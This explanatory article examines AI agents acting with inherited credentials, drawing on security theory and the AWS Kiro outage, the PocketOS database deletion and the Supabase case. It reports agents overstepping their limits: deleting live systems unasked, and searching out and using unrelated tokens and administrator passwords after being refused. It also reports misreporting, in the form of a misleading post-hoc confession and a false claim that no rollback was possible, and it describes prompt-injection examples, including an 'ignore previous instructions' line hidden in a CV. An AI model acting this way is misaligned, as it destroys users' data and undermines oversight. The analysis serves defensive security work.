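# AI agents with inherited credentials: service accounts, user logins and integration keys

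## Credentials and what changes when an AI agent holds them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. The tools may run commands on a computer, query a database, send email or click through a website. Most of these actions require a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do, such as a password, key or token. Organisations often connect an agent to their systems with a credential they already have. The agent then works inside an employee's logged-in session, under an older program's account, or with the key that a simpler chatbot used before it. An inherited credential is one that somebody issued for a person or a program and that an agent can now use.

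Reliable counts of how often this happens do not seem to exist. The blog post *Your AI Agent Is a Service Account That Can Improvise* gathers several surveys, most of them conducted or funded by security vendors. In July 2026 the password-manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 US employees, and 40% of the developers among them said they had given agents persistent access to systems or credentials. A few months earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, and about 82% said they had discovered agents in their systems during the past year that they had not known about. The company Token Security funded that survey and helped write it. These are self-reported answers to surveys backed by interested parties, but they suggest that the practice is common.

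Before acting on a request, a system checks who is asking (authentication) and whether that party may have what it asks for (authorization). In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for the entity to which a system grants permissions, and treat it as the unit of accountability. When an agent works under an employee's login, the principal is the employee. Authentication succeeds, the employee's permissions apply and the employee's name goes into the log, but none of this shows whether the employee wanted this particular action. More generally, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

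### Kinds of credential

The most familiar credential is a user's login. A person types a password, perhaps confirms it on a phone, and the website opens a session so they don't have to log in again for every page. The website usually does this with a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores and sends back with each request. According to the IETF's *Cookies* (2025), a draft standard from the body that maintains many of the internet's protocols, servers commonly put only a session identifier in the cookie and look up the rest on their side. Whatever operates the browser during the session therefore acts as the person. The designers assumed that someone at a keyboard would read the page before clicking and be accountable for the click.

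Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes a service account as an account for an application or computing workload "rather than a person", and says that an application which authenticates as the account can access everything the account can. Google Cloud also advises customers to include the application's name in the account's address, such as "travelexpenses" for a travel-expenses program. That advice makes sense only if each account serves one program and the program's job is specific enough to name.

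An API key is a long secret string that one program sends when it calls another through an application programming interface (API). Many integration credentials, the secrets that let one product call another, are API keys. Surapani and colleagues describe static API keys as bearer secrets, meaning that anyone who holds the key can use it, and the receiving service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. The permissions usually cover a whole account or endpoint, and someone has to revoke the key by hand. Developers issued such keys expecting them to stay on a server, inside code that the key's owner controlled.

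Personal access tokens fall between a login and a key. A person generates one in the settings of a service, such as a code-hosting site, and pastes it into a script, which can then act as that person without the password. Many services let the owner restrict the token to certain projects and choose an expiry date. The owner is expected to have written the script, or at least to have chosen it and to know roughly what it does.

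OAuth was developed to address the problems with giving passwords to outside applications, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists. The applications had to store the passwords, typically in readable form. They gained far more access than they needed, and the owner could neither limit how long the access lasted nor cut off one application without cutting off all of them. OAuth instead gives the application an access token with a lifetime and a scope, which limits what the application may do. In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to print her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the site trusts, and the server issues the printing service a token for her photos, so the service never sees her password.

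This is an improvement, and it works because everybody knows what a printing service does when they consent to it. But scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as "email.send" does not specify the task, the recipient or the limits on the content. The omission hardly matters for a program that sends newsletters, because its code settles all three, but with an agent they aren't settled until it composes the message.

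Most of these credentials are bearer tokens in practice: they work for whoever presents them, with no further proof of identity.

### What the designers took for granted

An administrator whose account could delete the production database will usually go a whole career without deleting it, because they notice when a command looks drastic and stop to ask a colleague. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before access, to give people a chance to judge whether the access is needed. Few organisations attach a prescript to each dangerous command, because they count on the account holder to hesitate unprompted.

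Agents may also hesitate, and many products make them stop for confirmation, but this behaviour comes from the model's training and the product around it. An inherited credential works the same without it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without deliberation. They argue that in current AI systems the zone includes any request that does not trigger a hard violation of the model's safety filters or system instructions. A request that looks harmless but is wrong in its context can therefore still go through. The researchers want tighter limits on irreversible acts, such as a financial trade, a database deletion or an email to an outsider, than on writing a draft. People also delete the wrong database,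 and *Your AI Agent Is a Service Account That Can Improvise* warns that operators who must confirm every read soon approve without looking.

Organisations relied on a program's fixed behaviour rather than its judgment. According to Surapani and colleagues, a conventional service account runs a stable program against predefined resources. An agent translates a goal into calls while it works, chooses among tools, and uses the results of one call to shape the next. *Your AI Agent Is a Service Account That Can Improvise* illustrates the difference with a backup job, which will never create a second identity and hand it half the work to finish faster.

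It was fairly safe to be careless about a program's permissions when the program followed a fixed path. Saltzer and Schroeder state the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Many service accounts violate the principle without visible consequence, because a program with no instruction to delete files does not delete them, even if its account allows it. An agent chooses its own steps, so once it holds the account, it may use any permission that the program left unused.

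Least privilege also becomes harder to apply, because the agent is given a goal and the necessary steps emerge only as it works. Its list of tools can grow as well. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments, without anyone deploying new code.

A language model may treat a sentence in the material it processes as an instruction, whereas a program that copies customer records does the same thing whatever the records contain. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system can still hide a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate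 for interview.

David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent that attack because the programmer fixes the command in advance and the database engine never interprets the user's input as part of it. David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no internal boundary between data and instructions. Training a model to prioritise its instructions, or marking untrusted passages, makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't create that boundary. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

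### Hardy's compiler

Programs misused their permissions on other people's behalf long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes an accident that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the account "nearly true" and says he changed inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff later altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license" so that it could write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the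 file's name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some customers might have legitimate access to it. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy observes that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. With an inherited credential, the permission stays the same and a different kind of program starts using it. In both cases, the permission and the program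 once suited each other, and a later change to one made the other wrong.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources that it could not keep apart. The customer's authority was meant for the debugging output and the licence for the statistics, but the operating system accepted either one for any file. Ambient authority is permission that applies to every request a program makes, regardless of who or what prompted the request. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its permissions for someone who lacks them.

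Browsers have the same weakness. According to the IETF draft, a hostile website can cause a visitor's browser to send a request of the attacker's choosing to, say, the visitor's bank. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, which authorizes the request even though the hostile site has never seen the cookie.

Least privilege would have only partly protected Tymshare. A licence for STAT alone would have kept the billing records safe, but Hardy points out that a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and wiped out the statistics. Narrow permissions limit the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still use its own authority where it should use the customer's. Tymshare also tried a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and state whose authority it was using. This handled the case at hand, since a request to open BILL on the customer's authority would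 fail. But some applications soon turned out to need more than two hats, and files were not the only things that needed protection.

### Capabilities, and why they help less here

Hardy's own remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may have access to the object named in it. In a capability system, the customer gives the compiler a ticket for the file instead of a file name. The ticket both identifies the file and permits writing to it. The compiler has its own ticket for writing statistics to STAT. A customer without a ticket for BILL cannot begin the attack, so the compiler needs no list of forbidden names. Hardy had a commercial interest in the idea, as an architect at the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities, but his reasoning holds regardless. Most computer systems nevertheless kept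 checking the identity of the account behind a request, and the credentials described above mostly follow that older pattern.

Capabilities help AI agents less than they helped Hardy's compiler. The compiler served its two purposes at two different places in its code, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model has no such separate places. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a retrieved email as one stretch of text, and nothing in the resulting tool call reliably shows which passage prompted it. If the agent holds capabilities from several parties, the model selects which one to present, and injected text can sway that selection. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and says that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion in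 a model.

Capabilities also require the person making a request to know which objects it involves. Hardy's customer had one output file in mind, but someone who tells an agent to "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, and neither party can list every record the work will involve in advance. The request lacks what Surapani and colleagues call an "authorization envelope", an explicit statement of the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and further delegation. Somebody has to write the envelope beforehand, or some mechanism has to issue permissions as the work proceeds.

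Part of the remedy still works if software outside the model enforces it. David C relays a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant would then have no more power while reading a stranger's mail than the stranger has. The rule restores Hardy's link between a request and the requester's authority. It would also block some useful work, because an assistant that files suppliers' invoices needs the accounting system while it is reading a supplier's text.

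Surapani and colleagues propose a more elaborate design that keeps one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. A checkpoint outside the model consults both records before each tool call and treats the model's output only as a proposal. Some other proposals would give agents their own identities, make delegation visible and exchange broad tokens for narrower ones. Others would issue permissions for a single task.

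### Four routes to harm

A hypothetical example shows how an inherited credential can do damage. Every night at two o'clock, a program copies a company's database into file storage and deletes backups older than thirty days. It runs under a service account that can read every table and write or delete files anywhere in the storage. This setup has worked for six years. The company then buys a chat assistant so that staff can ask questions about its records, and an engineer in a hurry connects the assistant through the backup account.

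An agent can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. Suppose the storage fills up and a technician asks the assistant to make some room. The assistant finds that the backups are the largest files and deletes them all, including last night's. The technician was entitled to ask, and the account allowed the deletion. The thirty-day rule would have prevented the loss, but it was written into the old program and never restricted the account itself.

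Prompt injection can let an outsider direct how an agent uses its credentials. For example, a customer writes in an order's delivery-notes field that any AI system reading the note should copy the customer table into the company website's public image folder. The backup program has copied such fields to storage for years without acting on their contents. But when a clerk makes a routine request for a summary of the week's orders, the assistant treats the note as an instruction and copies the table, which anyone with the right web address can then download.

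An ordinary request can expose data that the person asking isn't allowed to see. Suppose a warehouse worker asks the assistant what the shift manager earns. Only the payroll office may see salaries, but the assistant queries the database under the backup account, which can read every table, and returns the figure. The worker used no trick and may not have known about the restriction. This is the closest of the four cases to Hardy's compiler. A model with perfect resistance to injection would give the same answer unless the company also checked the worker's own permissions.

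A thief who steals a credential can use it without the agent. The key to the backup account is now stored in the assistant's configuration as well as the old program's, and someone could copy it from there or use an injected instruction to make the assistant print it. The key would then work from any computer. At that stage, better judgment in the model would not help, but a key that expires within minutes might. Surapani and colleagues discuss a stronger measure, proof-of-possession tokens, which work only for a caller that also controls a separate cryptographic key. These make a stolen token much less useful, but they do not establish that an agent chose its action for an authorized purpose, so they would not have protected the backups or the manager's privacy.

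## Coding agents with developers' permissions: the AWS outage and the PocketOS deletion

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands, usually on a developer's own computer, which often also holds the keys to the company's cloud account. Two accidents in which coding agents deleted live systems became public in early 2026, one at Amazon and one at a small company called PocketOS. Neither involved an attacker. In both, the receiving systems accepted a valid credential and carried out the request, as in the example of the chat assistant that deletes the backups. Amazon's engineers had let their agent work with their own permissions, whereas the PocketOS agent found a token that nobody had meant it to use.

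### The Cost Explorer interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, has a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they spend on its services. In mid-December 2025 the tool failed in one region. The Financial Times reported the failure two months later in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

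An environment here is the set of servers, settings and data that one copy of a service runs on. Engineers routinely rebuild test environments because starting clean is often quicker than finding the fault. If they rebuild a live environment, customers have no service until the rebuild is complete.

Amazon employees also told the newspaper that Kiro could do this because the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. They said such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers had not required it.

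Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* said it happened in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* prints the full statement along with Amazon's earlier comment that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted.

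The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second outage. Several employees told the Financial Times that an AI tool had played a central role in an earlier disruption, and three of them named Amazon Q Developer, the company's older coding assistant. Amazon first said that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In the rebuttal, it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements are consistent if the earlier event affected only an internal system, but Amazon has not explained them.

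### User error or AI error

Amazon's reply reads like a denial of the Financial Times' story, but the two accounts are compatible. The newspaper's sources describe how Kiro came to choose deletion, and Amazon explains why AWS allowed it. AWS would have refused Kiro's request if the engineer's role had excluded deletion. The excess permission would also have stayed unused, as it presumably had until then, if Kiro had picked a smaller repair. Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change and says only that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence".

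The two accounts differ mainly on whether the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. The role did allow anyone who held it to delete the environment, but that doesn't show whether an agent was more likely to do so than a fixed script or a cautious engineer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon has not published its internal postmortem, and neither side has offered figures, so the claim of coincidence remains untested.

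The phrase "broader permissions than expected" refers to the engineer's own access, not to permissions granted specifically for Kiro. As with an overpowered service account, the extra permissions were apparently noticed only after an agent used them.

After the incident, AWS added staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* concludes from this that no mandatory review existed before. The employees said a second approval was normal, which suggests that review was a custom engineers could skip. The new requirement adds the check that both accounts say was missing. A reviewer might have noticed the excess permission, which Amazon blamed, or the plan to delete, which the employees blamed. Amazon has not said whether software enforces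 the review or whether engineers are only told to ask for it.

Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, took a similar step in March 2026. The retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, and internal documents linked them to AI tools, according to Fortune (2026), which drew on the Financial Times. Under a briefing note quoted in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, junior and mid-level engineers had to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon described the engineering meeting held after the outages as normal business.

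### What Kiro asks before it acts

Amazon says in its defence that Kiro, by default, "requests authorization before taking any action". Kiro's public documentation only partly supports this, though the pages date from mid-2026 and the settings may have differed in December 2025. Kiro's *Autopilot* describes a default mode in which the agent edits files and runs commands without asking at each step. Kiro's *Privacy and security* adds that shell commands need the user's approval unless they match a list of commands the user has chosen to trust. Under these rules, Amazon's claim would be true of a cloud deletion run as a shell command, but not of a change to a file.

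Kiro compares only the beginning of a command with the patterns on its list of trusted commands. It does not analyse the rest of the command or check whether one line chains several commands together. A single asterisk on the list makes every command trusted. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources have said whether the engineer approved the December deletion, had trusted a pattern that covered it, or had switched the prompts off.

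Even a perfect prompt would not change what the agent can access. Kiro's documentation describes Supervised, the more cautious of its two modes, as "a code review workflow, not a security control", and the agent has the same capabilities in both modes. The agent may also use AWS credentials stored in the developer's environment. Kiro's *Security considerations*, written for the command-line version, warns that a request to "optimize my EC2 instances" might shut down running servers, and tells users that they are responsible for all actions Kiro performs. It recommends that anyone who turns the prompts off use credentials with minimal permissions. Amazon takes the same position in the dispute as it does with its customers, that whoever supplies the credential is responsible for what the agent does with it.

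### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted that database. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

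By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the environment PocketOS used for tests, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login or key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it chose to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk where a service keeps its data. It needed a credential that Railway would accept, so it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task.

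The agent then ran a single command. It used curl, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway's API the token, a volume's identifier and the name of an operation, volumeDelete. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume and seemed to have been deleted with it. The newest copy the company had elsewhere was three months old.

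Railway gives essentially the same account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the API honoured the request as it would one from an automated deployment script. Some press coverage differs on how the agent got access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says that Cursor "was allowed to operate with production-level access", which suggests that someone decided to grant it. Neither Crane nor Railway mentions such a decision.

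Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it produced what he calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume through the API would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's identifier. The text got a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence about the cause. A language model asked to explain an earlier action composes a plausible explanation from the conversation in front of it, and may have no better access to the reasons than a reader of the transcript. Agents' statements after an accident can also be wrong. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which an agent of the coding platform Replit deleted a production database and told the user that no rollback was possible, although the rollback worked.

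That Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Four kinds of Railway token

Crane writes that PocketOS created the token only to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of its services) through Railway's command-line program. But the token could do anything his account could. Railway offers four kinds of credential for its API, which Railway's *Public API* and Abdelwahab's post describe similarly.

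| Credential | What it reaches | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the account holder can reach, in every workspace | Personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace token | All resources in one workspace | A team's shared automation |
| Project token | One environment within one project | Deployments, automation for one service |
| OAuth token | Whatever the user grants on a consent screen | Outside applications that act for a user |

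The token at PocketOS was an account token, the broadest of the four types. Crane says that Railway's page for creating tokens gave no warning of this, and Railway largely concedes it. Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed but the page did not make the choice obvious, and that "the path of least resistance" led to more access than the work required. A customer still gets the broadest token by selecting "No workspace" from a menu, which someone in a hurry could easily mistake for the narrower option.

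In Railway's defence, its *Public API Reference* already stated in August 2025 that a token tied to a personal account has access to all the owner's resources, and told owners not to share it with anyone. A Railway project token was also limited to one environment, so Crane overstates when he says that the company's tokens could not be limited by environment and that each was effectively "root", the term for an account with unlimited power.

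Crane wanted a token that could change domain settings and nothing else, but Railway's documentation lists no such token. The account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, not in what they can do. A script that manages the web addresses of live services needs a token with access to production, and nothing in the documentation suggests that a project token for the production environment excludes the volumes there. Such a token would have protected PocketOS's other projects and environments, but probably not this database.

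OAuth comes closer to limiting an agent by kind of action. In instructions for AI agents from August 2026, Railway describes viewer, member and admin access to the workspaces or projects that the user picks, with access tokens that expire after an hour. An agent with viewer access could presumably look at a volume but not delete it. The levels are still coarse, because they follow the roles of people in a team, and none is limited to a single task such as editing domains.

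Only the person who created the PocketOS token knew its purpose. This did no harm while the owner used the token only to run domain commands through a command-line tool. But without a written record alongside the token, neither Railway's servers nor the agent could determine what it was for.

### An undo button for people

If a person had deleted the volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, Railway would have scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later, and the person could have undone it until then. Other changes in the dashboard wait in a list for review before they take effect. An API call to volumeDelete took effect immediately, and the customer could not undo it.

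The dashboard and the public API both gave access to the same volume, and according to Railway's documentation, the public API also powers the dashboard. Crane had the same authority through either one, so the 48-hour safeguard depended only on which he used. Railway had built it into the dashboard rather than into the permission to delete.

This was a reasonable design for its time. A deployment script cannot click a confirmation button, and its author expects a resource to be gone once the API reports it deleted. Abdelwahab describes the arrangement as a contract that such scripts relied on: authenticate, call the operation, and it runs. People need protection from slips as they work, whereas a script's author has ideally corrected any mistakes beforehand. An agent uses the API as a script does, but it chooses operations as it goes and can misjudge them as a person can. Railway's *Changelog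 #0288* describes the difference between people and agents this way: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." An agent using the API can therefore make the kinds of mistakes people make, without the safeguards people have.

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the operation by text message or email. Typing the name would hardly have helped, because the agent already had the volume's identifier and could have supplied the name just as easily. A text message to the owner's phone would have worked, but if Railway had required one, every script that deletes volumes unattended would have broken.

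Railway now delays volume deletions made through the API by 48 hours, as it does in the dashboard. The delay applies to every caller, so nobody has to work out whether a person, a script or an agent made the request. However, the application still loses its database until somebody restores it, and somebody has to notice the deletion in time. The delay also applies only to deleting the volume, so an agent with the database's own password could still empty every table.

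Kaya and colleagues, who make a database tool called LibreDB Studio, measured how much a database's built-in undo can do. They ran small, freely downloadable language models as agents on nine database systems, with tasks that invited mistakes. With default settings, agents destroyed protected records on Apache Cassandra in 62 of 432 trials, but the records could be restored every time because Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. With the same models on MySQL, 66 of 432 trials ended in permanent loss, although the researchers had purged a log that might have made some of the data recoverable on a real server. In about half of those 66 trials, the agents destroyed only a backup copy, not the original records.

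The length of the recovery window also matters. ClickHouse, another database in the study, lets users restore a dropped table for eight minutes by default. Crane says he alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, which is fast but might still have been too late for an eight-minute window.

### The data came back

Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. He assumed it could not, which was reasonable given the statement in Railway's own documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of the data.

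The disruption to the rental businesses lasted through a weekend, but the permanent data loss that made the story famous did not happen. Many accounts leave this out. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* ends with PocketOS running on its three-month-old backup, with significant gaps. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents with a machine-written summary, still lists "significant data loss".

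Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The API call had also deleted the backups' entries, so they looked unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway has since delayed that step as well. PocketOS was therefore saved by a copy that the token could not reach. Kaya and colleagues point out the same pattern in a case from February 2026, when a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club, an online community for data professionals, deleted a production database on AWS together with its automatic snapshots. The data came back a day later from a snapshot that AWS support held internally. Neither customer had arranged for the copy that rescued it, so luck played some part.

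Crane had also demanded tokens that customers can limit by operation. Railway has made less progress on this demand. Abdelwahab promised to review the page where customers create tokens, and the company now steers agents towards OAuth and its server for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. That server offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on disk. The fixed set prevents an agent from performing other operations, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in concluding from the server's design that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

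Railway later had its own problem with a credential that worked outside its purpose. In October 2026 an attacker broke partly out of the isolation around a customer build and stole a credential from Railway's build servers. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the company had intended the credential only for work needed to complete builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client and gave the attacker stored data from other builds. The attacker then obtained secrets from at most 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000. Railway invalidated every user session and token on 21 October. Because this was a deliberate attack and not an agent's mistake, it doesn't show whether Railway's April changes would have prevented another deletion like the one at PocketOS. It does show that a hosting company with every reason to think about scopes can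 still make a mistake it saw a customer make six months earlier.

### Who was at fault

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and says he will discuss the model's share of the blame another time. Many readers blamed Crane. Tom's Hardware found no statement from either Cursor or Anthropic.

The model started the chain of events, although the mismatch in staging was not an emergency and the agent could have stopped and asked. A tired engineer might have made the same wrong guess about the volume. The agent's search for a token is harder to excuse, because a developer who assigns a task in staging has implied which credentials it calls for. Crane emphasizes that the agent broke explicit rules, and the text he published from the agent quotes two. One, in capitals and with an expletive, told it never to guess, and by its own account it guessed. The other forbids destructive "git commands", which manage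 versions of source code, unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume violates the spirit of the git rule but not its wording, and a list of forbidden commands will always leave out some destructive actions.

It is unclear whether a better model would have prevented the deletion. Crane says he was using the best one on sale, and the best models have improved since. Yet Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that in July 2026 the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Two anecdotes cannot rule out that newer models make such mistakes less often, and they may well do so, but the second suggests that the mistakes still happen.

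Cursor's share of the blame depends on what its customers could expect. Crane quotes documentation that promises guardrails able to stop commands that could destroy production environments. Users have reported failures of Cursor's protections before. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists one report in which a command with faulty quotation marks wiped more than 350 gigabytes from a drive while Cursor's file-deletion protection was on. The PocketOS command would also have been hard for a filter to catch, because it was an ordinary web request made with a program that developers use daily, and only the text inside it specified a deletion. Kaya and colleagues tested a filter that looks for dangerous patterns in database commands. It stopped many scripted mistakes but missed commands reworded in a way they had published themselves. Crane's post does not say whether Cursor asked anyone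 to approve the command. If someone had turned off the approval prompts or clicked through one, some of Cursor's share belongs to PocketOS.

PocketOS kept a powerful token in a readable file on a machine where an agent worked, and had no recent backup outside Railway. Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the decision to give an agent access to production. PocketOS did not quite do that, but running an agent where it could read an unguarded production token had much the same effect, and Railway's documentation had included a warning about account tokens for months. In the company's defence, keeping tokens in files is extremely common, and until recently the main worry was that an outsider would steal them.

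Railway seems to bear the largest share of the blame, at least for the damage. The company made the broadest token the easiest to create, offered no token limited to domain work, and did not give API callers the undo it already had. It has admitted most of this, and it fixed the undo within days. If the fix had come a week earlier, the disruption to PocketOS would have lasted an afternoon, and few people would have heard of it. The model is more to blame than Railway for the attempt to delete. But Railway could build its safeguard once for every customer and every model, and nobody can yet fix a model's judgment in the same way.

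### A role handed over and a token found

Amazon's engineers knew that Kiro was working with their permissions. An organisation that knows this can list the roles its agents use, remove what they don't need and require a second person's approval before anyone uses a role on production. Peer review is a sensible answer to the Cost Explorer incident because somebody let the agent act on a live system, and a reviewer can check that decision before it takes effect.

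Nobody at PocketOS requested production access for the agent, so a review of access requests would have had nothing to examine. Giving the agent its own limited role would not have helped either, because it used a more powerful credential than its own. Kaya and colleagues confirmed this with a scripted deletion on three database systems where the agent's own account had minimal permissions. The script used an administrator's password made to look stolen, and the deletion succeeded on all three. They explain that limits on one account do not apply to someone who logs in as another.

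They also measured how often agents do this. In 4,032 trials with four small models, the agent worked under a restricted account while an administrator's name and password were stored in one of the application's tables. The agent saw the credential in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, nearly always after the database had refused its own account. Most of these 24 cases came from a task that required changing a table's structure, which the restricted account could not do but the administrator's could. Two of the four models accounted for all 24 cases. One used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and the other in 4 of 34.

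These models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the one at PocketOS, and the researchers made this count after seeing their results. The task they had designed for the purpose produced no cases, because the agents never found the password in 288 trials. In 127 of those trials, the agents tried to log in under guessed names such as "admin" or "root", and the databases refused every attempt. The figure of roughly one in four should therefore not be applied to commercial products, though it makes the PocketOS agent's behaviour look less unusual. Other researchers have asked whether agents choose more privilege than they need even when nothing blocks them.

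One trial in a supplementary run closely resembles the events at PocketOS. An agent was told to remove an unused table from staging, but it was denied access to the database. It tried and failed four times to log in under guessed names, then found the administrator's password in the production configuration table and used it to delete the staging table. It openly reported what it had done. Because the agent deleted the correct table, a manager who saw only the outcome might have been satisfied.

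The two situations are hard to separate on a developer's machine. Kiro's documentation says that the agent may access AWS credentials stored in the environment, and its command-line version reads files without asking unless the user changes the setting. Among other measures, Kiro recommends a separate named profile, which tells AWS's tools which credentials to use. But developers usually keep several profiles in the same files, and choosing one for the agent does not hide the others from it. NIST, the US standards agency, has warned about agents that run under local user accounts for related reasons. Railway's August instructions tell an agent on a user's machine to work through the command-line program, in a session created by the user's own login. This removes the problem of a forgotten token in an unrelated file, but the agent again works with a credential made for a person. This time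 the person has logged in through the browser and should at least know that the credential is there.

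## A database key that bypasses access rules: Supabase

Nobody set out to harm Amazon or PocketOS, but in July 2025 the AI security company General Analysis showed that an outsider could direct a coding agent with a single support ticket. General Analysis ran the test on a project at Supabase, which hosts databases for websites and apps. The agent had access that was exempt from the database's rules about who may see which records.

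### Two customers' tickets

Suppose a small shop keeps its customers' support requests in a Supabase table named "tickets":

| Ticket | Customer | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | My invoice shows my old address |
| 2 | Ben | The discount code does not work |
| 3 | Ben | Please cancel my second order |

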